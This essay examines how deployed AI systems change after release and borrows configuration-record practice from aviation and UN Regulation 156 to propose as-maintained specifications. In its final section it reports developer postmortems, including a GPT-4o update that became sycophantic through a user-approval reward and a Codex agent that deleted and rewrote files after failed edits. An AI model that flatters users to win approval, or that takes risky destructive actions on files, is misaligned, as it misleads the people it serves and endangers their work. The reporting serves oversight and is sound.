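# As-maintained specifications for deployed AI systems: recording how behaviour changes after release

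## The idea of an as-maintained specification, and the parts of a deployed AI system that change

An as-maintained specification describes a machine in its present condition, after years of use, wear, repair and modification. Engineers distinguish it from the as-designed specification, which describes what the designers intended, and the as-built specification, which records what the factory delivered. The three often differ. Makers and operators of aircraft and other long-lived equipment keep as-maintained records because mechanics and inspectors have to know which parts are in the machine today. AI systems also change after release, but their published descriptions usually stay the same. Whether they need an as-maintained record too is an open question. The term is borrowed from manufacturing and has no established use for AI.

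*An illustrated glossary of ambiguous PLM terms used in discrete manufacturing* (Pinquié, Rivest and colleagues, 2015) uses a bicycle throughout to clarify the vocabulary of product lifecycle management, the discipline of tracking a product from first idea to disposal. Suppose the drawings for a bicycle call for a certain chain and brake pad. The supplier of the pads runs short, so the factory fits another make and notes the substitution against the serial number. Six years later the owner has replaced the chain twice, fitted a larger rear sprocket and worn down the rims. A mechanic who orders parts from the drawings will get the wrong pads, and one who relies on the factory's note will get the wrong chain length.

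Commercial definitions are similar. CMstat's *Hardware Configuration Items in As-X Configuration Management by Aerospace & Defense Contractors*, a software vendor's guide, defines as-designed as the released list of parts and as-built as what the finished item contains, including variances and substitutions. In SAP's *As-Built Configuration*, a documentation page for business software, the as-built description covers the structure of one serial-numbered assembly and the condition or history of its components. Users record later changes in an as-maintained configuration.

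Pinquié and colleagues define a configuration as the state of a product's structure at a given time, and a baseline as a configuration formally approved at a milestone. NASA uses four baselines. The last is the as-deployed baseline, set at the review where a system is judged ready to fly. NASA's engineers judge every later change against the current baseline and keep a running record of the current and historical configurations. The as-maintained description is therefore best understood as the last approved baseline plus everything that has happened since.

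### The three descriptions applied to AI

The as-designed description has a fairly clear counterpart in AI. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers in several countries have begun to publish documents describing how they intend their models to behave. The best known are OpenAI's Model Spec (2024) and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models.

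Both companies say these are statements of intent. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly descriptive and partly a target, usually set zero to three months ahead of what the models do. OpenAI gives four reasons why its production models fall short of it: training may lag behind a revision, training may accidentally teach the wrong thing, no training covers every situation, and a model may generalise from its training in ways nobody intended. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) likewise notes a gap between intention and reality. The document applies to the mainline Claude models, and Anthropic says that some specialised models do not fully fit it. A mismatch between a model's behaviour and its maker's document is therefore weak evidence that anything has changed since release, because the mismatch may have been there from the start.

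The Spec is also limited in scope. OpenAI points out that it covers the model and not the whole product, which also includes memory, custom instructions, monitoring and policy enforcement. The Spec is still useful without these parts, but it is not enough to maintain the whole product.

The documents of intent also change. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its earlier constitution, a list of standalone principles, with a long text that explains the reasons behind them, and promised to keep the version on its website up to date. OpenAI revised the Model Spec at least twice in 2026. In August it clarified how assistants should handle false premises and removed guidance meant for models that predate step-by-step reasoning, according to its *Model Release Notes*. On 29 October it reorganised the whole document around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and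 beneficial AI*. OpenAI said at the time that its models did not yet fully reflect the new text, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters.

How much such a revision matters for judging a model depends on the clause. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. One change concerned the rule that a model should control the side effects of its actions. OpenAI moved this rule from "root" authority, which no user or developer can override, to "user" level, which an explicit instruction from the user can override. On paper, a model that refuses such an instruction complied with the Spec on 28 October and broke it on 29 October, even though the model had not changed. (Mowshowitz relays an assessment by Claude Opus that the move makes no functional difference, because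 of what users could already do.) The same problem affects OpenAI's own measurements. When OpenAI scored successive models for compliance with the Spec, it attributed most of the improvement to better models and a small part to scoring older models against newer policies. OpenAI publishes the October text under its own date, so an observer can at least say which version a model is being held to.

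The nearest equivalent to the as-built description is the system card, a report that a developer publishes alongside a new model with the results of its tests. It describes the model as delivered, faults included. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* names the company's system cards as a place where it reports how Claude's behaviour departs from what the company intended. But a system card mostly reports measured behaviour and seldom gives a full list of parts, and it may lack a serial number, which every as-built record of an aircraft has. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses the term "snapshot binding" for a safety document that names a permanent identifier through which outsiders can still call the exact model tested. Without such an identifier, a reader cannot tie the report to the model now in service. The paper's survey of nine providers found none that published enough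 for an outsider to check the match.

No document serves as an as-maintained specification in the same way, though release notes and changelogs come closest. On 22 January 2026, for instance, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* included an entry on a new system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant, one of the models in ChatGPT at the time. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before the user's conversation. OpenAI wrote that the model's default personality would become more conversational and better at adapting its tone. The entry gives the date, the component that changed and the direction of the change, but not the old or new wording or any measurement of the effect.

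Such entries are like repair receipts for a bicycle. The owner can work out the bicycle's condition from them only if none is missing and the starting point is known. With AI, even a complete list of parts would not let anyone predict behaviour with much confidence. However, model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, are data in a file and do not wear out as bicycle parts do. Nearly every change in a hosted system begins with somebody's action, deliberate or mistaken, and that person or company could in principle record it.

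### The parts that can change

A provider makes the model, a host runs it on its computers, and a deployer builds a product on it. These may be three separate organisations, but often one company fills two or all of these roles. Abraham and Bucknall sort the changes these organisations can make after release into three groups. Model-layer changes affect the weights or how a computer stores them. System-layer changes affect the components around the model, such as prompts, filters and routing. Surface-layer changes affect what reaches the user, for instance when a chatbot and the developer interface behave differently under one model name, or when a service swaps models mid-session. Abraham and Bucknall argue that current rules mostly apply to the model layer, while many of the changes happen in the other two.

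**Weights.** A provider can replace the weights or alter them by fine-tuning, which is further training on additional data. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has offered a model under the name deepseek-chat since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall found from the company's changelog that the model behind that name had gone through several versions, including DeepSeek V2.5.

**Numerical precision and hardware.** A computer stores each weight with a limited number of digits. A host can save memory and money by quantising the model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits. If a host moves a model from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, the model's design and name stay the same, but the rounding changes and so do some of the answers. Changing chips can have a similar though usually smaller effect, because different chips may add up the same numbers in a different order.

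**System prompt.** Rewriting a system prompt takes minutes and no training, which makes it one of the easiest ways to change how a model behaves for every user at once. The GPT-5.2 Instant update is an example.

**Safety classifiers** are separate, smaller models that screen requests or answers and block some of them. If a provider makes its chemistry filter stricter, a teacher who got an answer in March may get a refusal in April, even though nobody has altered the main model's weights. Abraham and Bucknall call such a change a "silent update" if it materially affects users and the provider doesn't disclose it with a named version and a date. OpenAI's note about GPT-5.2 Instant at least includes both.

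**Retrieval.** Many products search a collection of documents and add what they find to the model's input. If a law firm rebuilds its library's index, its assistant may start to cite a different edition of a statute.

**Tools.** A model can also act through other software. In September 2026, OpenAI added computer use to its Agents API, the interface developers use to run its agents, so that they could complete tasks in a web browser. An agent that can fill in a form poses different risks from one that can only describe it, even if both use the same model.

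**Routing.** A service may send each request to one of several models or groups of machines. In 2025 Anthropic traced part of a decline in Claude Sonnet 4's quality to misrouted requests, which made up as many as 16% of requests according to *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026). Two people using the same model on the same afternoon could therefore have given different but accurate accounts of its behaviour.

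The **reasoning effort** setting controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. If a provider lowers the default from high to medium, users get quicker replies, but probably worse ones on hard problems.

The **harness** is the software that manages a model's prompts, tools, memory and context. A coding agent's harness might start summarising the early part of a long session to save space. If the summary omits an instruction from the first hour, the agent will break it in the third hour, and it will look to the user as if the model has become less careful.

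**User memory.** Some assistants store facts about a person and use them in later conversations. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reported that OpenAI's October revision of the Model Spec added a subsection on how models should use memories and other context to understand what people want. Memory is the item in this list most like ordinary wear, because it builds up through use, differs from one person to the next, and changes without any decision by the provider's staff.

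Different parties control these layers. The provider usually chooses the weights and classifiers, the host chooses the numerical precision and hardware, and the deployer chooses the retrieval setup, most of the tools and its own system prompt. Any one of them may therefore not have the full configuration, and it is possible that none of them does.

### Snapshots and aliases

Developers' main protection against unannounced change is the model's name, which can be either a snapshot identifier or an alias. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, and its identifier is meant never to point to anything else. An alias is a stable name that the provider can redirect to newer snapshots. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat works as an alias, as do the auto-updated names on Google's cloud platform, which Google says always point to the latest stable Gemini model. Anthropic also warns developers that its aliases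 change over time.

An alias lets a developer use the newest model without editing any code, but it causes problems when somebody mistakes it for a snapshot. The industry's use of these terms can add to the confusion. OpenAI announced in its *Changelog* on 24 November 2026 that it had updated "the chat-latest snapshot", which points to the newest model in ChatGPT, and said that the underlying model would continue to change regularly. In the usual sense of the words, chat-latest is an alias, not a snapshot. OpenAI recommended its GPT-6.2 family for production use instead.

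Developers can pin a snapshot by calling it by its permanent identifier. This should keep the weights fixed, but it does not generally guarantee that the classifiers in front of them, the routing behind them or the precision at which a host runs them will stay the same. Abraham and Bucknall make a related point about two settings that developers use to get repeatable answers: a temperature of zero, which makes the model pick its most likely next word each time, and a fixed random seed. These settings reduce variation within a snapshot but do not guarantee that the same snapshot will be available next month.

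People who use a chat application have less information, often only a product name. When Chishti and colleagues compared seven Claude models through the web interface, they could record the visible name and the time of each test but had to treat the version as approximate.

### What counts as drift

Behavioural drift is a change over time in how a deployed system responds to the same inputs, beyond its ordinary variation from one run to the next. Chishti and colleagues define it more narrowly, as unintended change that can violate what an application expects. Their definition suits a deployer, but under it the same update could count as drift for one customer and not for another. The broader definition is better for a record of the system itself.

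Let P_t(y | x) be the probability that a system gives answer y to input x at time t. Behavioural drift is a change in P_t for at least some inputs. Two different answers to the same question may be random variation rather than drift, because language models normally choose their words partly at random and can produce both answers from the same P_t.

Random variation and a real change in the model are easy to mix up in small tests. Chishti and colleagues ran each of their prompts three to five times and saw some responses pass every check in one run and fail in another. They also report that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, which in their view suggests a silent change in Anthropic's infrastructure. They may be right, but chance could produce the same result. If an unchanged model passes such a test nine times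 in ten, the chance of five passes in a row is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and the chance of at least one failure in five is about 0.41. A day with no failures followed by a day with at least one would then occur in about a quarter of all comparisons (0.59 × 0.41 ≈ 0.24). Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave stable results on both days, which slightly supports their reading but doesn't settle it. A null test, in which the tester compares an unchanged model with itself, would show how much apparent drift is noise.

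Machine-learning engineers also use "drift" in an older sense, for changes in the world around a fixed model. Suppose a bank trains a fraud detector on several years of card payments and then leaves it unchanged. Customers start to shop in new ways, criminals adopt new tricks, and the detector makes more mistakes. In the notation above, P is the same as before, but the mix of inputs x has changed (data drift), or the correct answer for a given x has changed (concept drift). Engineers usually correct for both by retraining the model, which deliberately changes its behaviour.

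Figures from live use cannot show which of the two senses applies. If a chatbot refuses 2% of requests in April and 4% in May, its provider may have tightened a filter, or its users may have started asking about riskier subjects. To find out which, someone has to send the same prompts in both months and score the answers by the same rules, which is called running a test battery.

Memory makes it harder to separate an AI system from its input. After an assistant stores new facts about a user, the same typed question can produce a different answer. The system has changed from the user's point of view, but if the system is defined as the weights alone, only the input has changed, because the model receives the stored facts along with the question. Both descriptions are correct, so whoever keeps a record of drift has to specify which parts count as the system before anyone can use the record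 to settle a complaint.

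## How aircraft, cars and other long-lived machines keep such records

Configuration management is the engineering term for keeping a product's description consistent with the product itself. The usual starting point is ISO 10007, ISO's *Quality management* (2017), a set of voluntary international guidelines. American industry has its own standard, EIA-649, and the US military applies its principles to equipment through a handbook, according to the summary in EverySpec's *MIL-HDBK-61 Rev. A*. British defence contracts use Defence Standard 05-057, the Ministry of Defence's *Configuration Management of Defence Materiel* (2022).

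All of them divide the work in much the same way. The US Defense Standardization Program (2014) lists five functions: planning, identification, change management, status accounting, and verification and audit. In planning, an organisation decides how to carry out the other four.

### The working parts

Identification means deciding which parts get their own entry and giving each one a permanent name. Under the British standard, a contractor selects these "configuration items" by criteria such as legal requirements, safety and whether mechanics will need to replace the part in service. Software that affects how the product works must be included. The contractor may never reuse or change a serial number, even when rework gives the item a different part number. A software item needs a name or number, a version identifier and a link to its design documents and release date, so an AI model alias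 such as chat-latest would not be enough.

Change control determines who may approve a change. The British standard requires a named authority at every point in a contract, usually a committee called a configuration control board. The contractor's board decides during development. Once the UK Ministry of Defence accepts the product, the ministry decides, even if the contractor still does the work. For military aircraft, the ministry's *RA 5301* specifies who sits on the board: the official responsible for the airworthiness of that type, the design organisation, the manufacturer, the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and specialists if needed. The ministry expects each change to be assessed across the whole aircraft. Its officials also have to consider the flight simulators, because a pilot who trains on an outdated one may reach for a switch that has moved.

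This record-keeping is called status accounting. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Configuration Management Aide Memoire* (2017), each item's record holds its current and earlier build states, the history of changes, authorised changes still pending, and the proposals that the board rejected. A spreadsheet will do for a simple product, but the Dreadnought class of nuclear submarine has purpose-built software, which the manufacturer and the ministry can both open, with different rights to amend it. The Australian Department of Defence's *Configuration Status Accounting Report* (2020) covers the design, the status of changes and the actual configuration of the equipment.

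An approved modification can take a long time to reach every aircraft. A board may approve a new fuel pump in January, and the last aircraft in the fleet may not get it until the following year. Until then, some aircraft have the old pump and others the new one, and a mechanic cannot tell from a list of approved changes which pump a particular aircraft has. Under RA 5301, a separate manager therefore tracks each modification by tail number, the registration of the individual aircraft. Each aircraft has its own as-maintained record, in addition to the design record for its type.

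An audit compares a product with its records. In a functional audit, inspectors check whether the product performs as required. In a physical audit, they check whether its parts match its documents, and in a software audit, they check whether the loaded code matches its listing. The ministry's guide calls for audits before the ministry accepts a product, and allows further audits in service, either after an upgrade or at intervals.

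### A turbine disc and its papers

A high-pressure turbine disc carries the blades that hot gas spins inside a jet engine. If the disc breaks up at speed, the casing may not contain the pieces, so mechanics must retire it at a fixed age, even if it looks undamaged. Such a component is called a life-limited part.

The Civil Aviation Authority's *M.A.305 Aircraft continuing airworthiness record system*, the British version of a European regulation, requires the operator to record how much of a life-limited part's life has been used and to keep an in-service history that supports the figure. Suppose an engine disc has a limit of 15,000 cycles, where a cycle is roughly one flight. It serves 6,000 cycles in one aircraft, then a workshop moves it to an engine on another, where it serves 5,000 more. It has 4,000 cycles left, but the operator can only know this from the records, because the disc's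 appearance doesn't show it. The trade has a standard form for the history. The version described in the Aviation Suppliers Association's *LLP Tracking Sheet Guidelines* (2016) has the part's "birth record" in the first row and separate columns for the operator and aircraft.

The serial number links the rows because it identifies the individual disc and stays the same throughout. The part number describes what the disc now is, so it can change when a workshop modifies the disc. In an example from Bentley (2016), a note on component records written for an aviation training firm, the part number goes from 1234-02 to 1234-03.

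Other entries record what people have done to the disc or decided about it. For such a disc, the CAA's *GM M.A.305(d) Aircraft continuing airworthiness record system* lists the release certificates and detailed papers for modifications and repairs, for the latest scheduled maintenance and for any unscheduled work since. The operator also has to track airworthiness directives, which are a regulator's orders to inspect, alter or replace something after a safety problem is found. Under the American rule, eCFR's *§ 91.417 Maintenance records*, the owner records the number and revision date of each directive, how the aircraft complies and, if the action recurs, when it is next due. Sometimes a directive covers a type of part but does not apply to a particular one, perhaps because the fault was confined to one batch of metal. Under the CAA's *AMC M.A.305(c)1 Aircraft continuing airworthiness record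 system*, the record should then give the reason, so that a later reader can tell that the directive did not apply and was not simply overlooked.

The record also includes permitted deviations. The American military handbook *MIL-HDBK-61A* has a procedure for requesting one. In civil aviation the usual form is the deferred defect, a known fault that the operator may leave unrepaired for a while. A broken reading light might qualify, but a cracked turbine disc would not. The British rule requires a current list of deferred defects and deferred maintenance tasks.

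After maintenance, a signed certificate of release to service must go into the aircraft's record within 30 days. The American rule requires a description of the work, the date, and the signature and certificate number of the person who approved the aircraft's return to service. Under the British rule, anyone who corrects an entry must leave the original legible.

Aircraft record-keeping rules are strictest for parts whose history determines whether they are safe, and they allow some other records to be discarded. In the United States, an owner may discard the records of a routine job after a year, or once later work supersedes it, but records of the current status of life-limited parts and airworthiness directives must pass to the buyer when the aircraft is sold. European practice has been similar. Bentley pointed out that "back to birth", a phrase many in the trade use for a complete history,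 does not appear in the European regulations, and that hours and cycles will not be available for every component.

Mechanics remove the disc at 15,000 cycles. EASA, the European aviation regulator, wrote in its amending text for these rules that such a part must not re-enter the supply system unless someone has formally extended its life. The Federal Aviation Administration accepts several ways of preventing this, including storing the part separately with a record of its number and life status, or mutilating it beyond repair.

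EASA's text also provides for a full review of each aircraft's records. The reviewer checks, among other things, that the flight manual matches the aircraft's configuration, that every modification and repair is recorded and complies with the rules, that no part has passed its limit, and that the current weight and balance statement is correct. This review would not by itself find a part that someone had fitted without recording it.

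A British Airways accident in June 1990 showed what can happen when replacement parts aren't checked against the specification. As the BAC One-Eleven climbed through about 17,300 feet, a cockpit windscreen blew out and the rush of air pulled the captain halfway through the gap. The crew held on to him until the co-pilot landed at Southampton, and he survived. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch's 1992 report on the accident to G-BJRT traced the failure to the bolts. A maintenance manager had recently replaced the windscreen, matching the new bolts by eye to the old ones without checking the parts catalogue. The old bolts were already the wrong ones, slightly shorter than those in the catalogue, but they had held. Of the 90 new bolts, 84 were too narrow. The investigators recommended, among other things, that the Civil Aviation Authority re-examine the practice of letting engineers certify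 their own safety-critical work.

The earlier substitution probably stayed in place because it caused no visible harm at first. It caused harm later, when somebody assumed that the aircraft's existing configuration was the standard one.

### UN Regulation No. 156

Aviation rules developed around physical hardware. The closest precedent for software that changes after sale is *UN Regulation No. 156* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It applies to cars, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles that can receive software updates.

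Under type approval, an authority tests a sample vehicle against technical regulations on braking, steering and so on, and the manufacturer may then sell any number of copies. Years later, an over-the-air update can change how all those copies brake or steer, but the test report will still describe the old behaviour.

Regulation 156 ties the software to the approval with an identifier called the RXSWIN, the "RX Software Identification Number", where X stands for the number of a technical regulation. *UN R156*, a page on the vehicle-rules site GlobalAutoRegs, gives the example of steering. Steering comes under Regulation 79, so the software relevant to a steering approval has an RX79SWIN. For each identifier, the manufacturer keeps a register of all the relevant software before and after every update, with version numbers and a means of checking them, such as hash values. A hash is a short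 code calculated from a file, and changing even one digit of the file will almost certainly change the code. An inspector can read the identifier or the software versions through the car's diagnostic port and compare them with what the manufacturer has declared.

Before releasing an update, the manufacturer has to work through a set of questions and keep the answers:

1. Which other systems depend on the one that is about to change?
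2. Is the update compatible with the last known hardware and software of the vehicles that will receive it?
3. Does it alter any parameter on which an approval rests?
4. Does it add, alter or switch on a function that was absent or off at the time of approval? If so, do the approval documents need new entries, and do the old test results still cover the vehicle?
5. Does it affect any other system that the vehicle needs for safe operation?

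An update that makes the music player faster would probably pass every question. One that lets the steering assistant work at higher speeds would fail the fourth, because nobody had tested the assistant at those speeds. The manufacturer would then need an extended or new approval, and the RX79SWIN would change.

The identifier changes only in such a case. If a programmer fixes a minor bug in the steering software and the approval still stands, the RX79SWIN stays the same while the register gains a new version number. Two cars with the same RX79SWIN may therefore run different code, by design. The identifier shows which approval the software falls under, and the hash shows which files are in the car. A snapshot identifier for an AI model is closer to the hash. AI has no established counterpart to the RXSWIN. Such a label would change when, and only when, the published safety tests stopped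 covering the system.

Manufacturers answer the five questions themselves, and the approval authority mostly checks that their process for doing so is sound. Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, describes its work under the regulation as audit-based, with interviews as well as documents. The Dutch authority, RDW, says in *Software updates* that it issues its certificate for at most three years and can withdraw it early. The fourth question is the weak point, because a manufacturer that wrongly answers no will not ask for a new approval. But the manufacturer must still document what each update was for, which systems it might affect and whether it sought approval, so the authority can examine those records if it later becomes suspicious.

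The regulation also requires the manufacturer to be able to tell owners, before installation, what an update is for and which functions it changes. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must be able to go back to the previous version or enter a safe state.

The system is still being developed. In the European Union, the regulation has generally covered new vehicle types since July 2024. Since July 2026 it has also applied to new complete vehicles whose makers send out updates that affect approved characteristics after registration. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* reports that the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted a first series of amendments in November 2025, with 42 votes in favour and none against. According to an action plan from the same month, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the regulation requires proof of compliance at particular points in time, not only when a vehicle goes on sale,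 and approvals still need a numbering system that reflects this. A proposal of May 2026 would add software identification to 13 regulations, including those on braking and steering. Germany reported a case in which one authority had certified a manufacturer's update process and another had approved the vehicle, which made assessment and enforcement harder.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

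Model weights do not wear out, so AI has no use for the parts of an aircraft record that count hours and cycles or set the age at which a part must be removed. The rest of the record is mostly a list of decisions: modifications, repairs, directives, tolerated defects and signatures. The list of tolerated defects looks especially easy to borrow. A provider that knows its model mishandles a certain kind of request, and has put off the fix until next month, could record the defect and the date the fix is due.

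Each aircraft needs its own logbook because aircraft of one type become different as their owners repair and modify them. A provider that hosts a model can change it for every user in an afternoon, so one record could serve them all, at far less cost per user than an airline pays. But a mistake also reaches every user at once. When a fleet receives a new pump over 18 months, problems can show up in the first few aircraft, which can be compared with those that still have the old pump. The old version of a hosted model may be gone by the time anyone thinks to compare. Providers can reduce this problem by releasing updates in stages and keeping the earlier version available, much as Regulation 156 requires cars to be able to restore theirs. During a staged release, though, several configurations share one name for a week or two, and a user with a complaint needs to know which one produced the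 response.

Models that anyone can download are more like second-hand aircraft. Thousands of owners fine-tune, compress and re-host them, so the copies diverge. The seller of an American aircraft must transfer its status records to the buyer, but no comparable records have to accompany model weights copied from a website.

Roughly speaking, the physical audit carries over to AI systems and the functional audit does not. A provider can hash the weights on its servers and confirm in minutes that they are the approved ones, which is a better check than any mechanic can make on a turbine disc. It can do the same for the system prompt and most of the settings. Customers cannot run these checks because they never hold the files. The functional audit is harder for everyone. A braking regulation contains a finite list of requirements, and a car that meets them on the test track can be expected to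 meet them on similar roads. A language model, however, accepts any text. If an update introduces a fault that affects one prompt in 10,000, a test of 1,000 prompts drawn at random from real use has only about a 10% chance of triggering it (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095).

In the United Arab Emirates' version of the airworthiness rules, replacing a component with a fully interchangeable one does not count as a modification, provided the holder of the design approval has published that the two are interchangeable (Sassofia, 2023). The requirement to record modifications also excludes entertainment software and navigation databases. Such exemptions keep a record short enough to read. Because AI systems are hard to test, a provider would struggle to declare two versions interchangeable with the same confidence, even if one were a quantised copy of the other's weights. An AI record will either have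 to include many changes that turn out not to matter, or rely on somebody's judgement about which ones do.

AI systems most resemble these machines in the way small changes add up. A shorter system prompt, a lower default for reasoning effort, and a harness that summarises old messages sooner might each pass review, but together they could produce an agent that forgets its instructions and does not stop to check. Ten changes make 45 pairs, and testing every combination would take 1,024 configurations. Aircraft designers have the same problem but can control it better, because they can specify what passes between a pump and the pipe next to it. The parts of an AI system interact largely through the text that the model reads, where a sentence meant for one purpose can affect everything else. Testing the whole configuration after each change, as well as the part that changed, is probably the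 best available substitute for such a specification.

It also matters which earlier version the tester compares the new one with. Suppose a provider blocks any update that lowers the score on a safety test by more than two points, and always compares the new version with the one just before it. Ten updates that each lower the score by one point would all pass, taking it from 95 to 85. If the provider compared each version with the last formally approved baseline instead, it would block the third update. The One-Eleven's windscreen failed for a similar reason, because the manager compared the new bolts with the old ones and not with the catalogue.

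The fourth question of Regulation 156 seems the most useful of the borrowed ideas. Before changing a filter or a system prompt, a provider can ask whether the results in its system card will still cover the system, and record the answer with a name and a date. This doesn't require a complete list of behaviours. US regulators already apply a related idea to AI medical devices by letting makers get some changes approved in advance.

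The institutions that enforce these records will be harder to copy than the records themselves. An aircraft mechanic's signature counts because a regulator can ask to see the records and can take away the mechanic's certificate. The British defence standard requires that someone always have the authority to decide on changes. In AI, the provider, the host and the deployer can each change the system without asking the others. Vehicle regulators face a similar difficulty with lorries and vans that one company starts building and another completes. In 2026, five years after Regulation 156 came into force, they were still discussing how to apply it to these vehicles.

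## What developers found when they investigated complaints

An outside body investigated the One-Eleven accident, but when a hosted AI model gets worse, the company that runs it usually investigates itself and decides what to publish. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, all published accounts of such investigations in 2025 and 2026. Like medical case reports, these accounts each describe one case in detail, and readers can't tell from them how common such problems are. But they do give dates, causes and remedies, and several explain why the company's own tests didn't detect the problem.

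### Faults that came from training

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) a week later.

OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This update combined several candidate improvements that had each looked beneficial individually, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the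 main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update then went through the usual checks. Offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. The safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand thought its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease.

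The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because it measured users' approval, which OpenAI had partly trained the model on. A model that had learned to please users would therefore do well on the test. The expert testers were the only people in the process whose judgement did not depend on whether the model had pleased its users.

By Sunday 27 April, early use and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Staff changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The update had been in use for four or five days. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let behavioural problems block a launch even when the evidence was only qualitative, and sometimes try updates on volunteers first. It also admitted that it had not announced the update, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that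 its release notes had contained too little information.

Another training fault was harmless but lasted for months. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and staff began to look into its verbal habits. One was frequently mentioning goblins, gremlins and similar creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to the training of "Nerdy", a personality that users could choose for ChatGPT. The company had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them during that training. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as everywhere else. A feedback loop in training spread the habit to the other modes.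 OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the faulty reward.

### Faults in serving the model

In August 2025, three separate but overlapping faults in the systems that run Claude caused problems for Anthropic's users. The faults were unrelated to training. Sam McAllister wrote the company's account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025).

The first fault began on 5 August, when the routing software started to send some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a coming version with a much longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. At first this affected about 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads traffic across servers, increased the share, and it peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The routing was "sticky", so a user whose first message went to the wrong server would probably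 have the next one sent there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud and was below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished distributing the fix on 18 September.

The second fault was a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. From 25 August Claude occasionally put a Thai or Chinese character in the middle of an English answer, or made an obvious syntax error in code. This lasted until 28 August for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and until 2 September for Sonnet 4.

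The third bug was in the code that chooses each token, which is a word or a piece of one. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, and the software discards the unlikely ones and picks at random among the rest. Parts of Anthropic's code compared these probabilities at 16-bit precision and other parts at 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens first, and the most likely token sometimes disappeared. Engineers had noticed a symptom of this in December 2024 and written a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in a fast approximate method for finding the most likely tokens, which returned completely wrong results for certain models and batch sizes. This bug came and went depending on which operations ran before it and even on whether debugging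 tools were switched on. Anthropic reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It also reversed the change for Sonnet 4, although it had not been able to reproduce the fault there, and then replaced the approximate method with an exact one.

None of the company's benchmarks or safety tests had detected the problems users were reporting. One reason, according to the postmortem quoted by Willison (2025) in *Anthropic*, is that "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes." The routing fault was also rare early on. At a rate of 0.8%, a test of 500 questions sent through the ordinary route would have met it about four times, and Claude might still have answered all four correctly. Privacy rules also slowed the search by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

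Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), was most interested in the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically. He pointed out that the published test for the compiler bug only prints its output for somebody to read. His criticism seems fair for that bug, although a test would have had to use one of the batch sizes that triggered it. It applies less well to the routing fault, where each server may have worked as designed but received the wrong requests. Anthropic's remedy for that fault was to run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

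OpenAI ran a similar investigation that autumn and found no main cause. Users of Codex, its coding agent, had been complaining since around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September. The company's own staff had noticed nothing, and its headline product figures were normal. In late October a small team spent a working week solely on proposing and testing explanations. Thibault Sottiaux, who led Codex, reported the results in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, published under his online name (Tibo, 2025).

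The team first made the system simpler and easier to observe. It moved all OpenAI employees to the same setup as outside customers. It removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn code on or off without a new release, and planned to remove 80 more. The team also rebuilt the feedback command so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the exact machine that produced it. The engineers were soon sorting more than 100 reports a day.

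They found several small problems:

- Some older hardware gave slightly worse results. The team found signs of this in a statistical model of which users kept coming back, and tests on each type of machine supported it. OpenAI took that hardware out of service.
- More sessions were using compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation and carries on from the summary. Tests confirmed that performance fell with each further compaction in a session. OpenAI stopped the system from summarising its own summaries and added a warning for users.
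- A bug in the software that constrains the model's choice of tokens made it switch languages in mid-sentence, in one example from English to Korean. OpenAI put the share of affected sessions below 0.25%.
- When an edit to a file failed, the model sometimes deleted the file and wrote it again, which was risky if something interrupted it in between.

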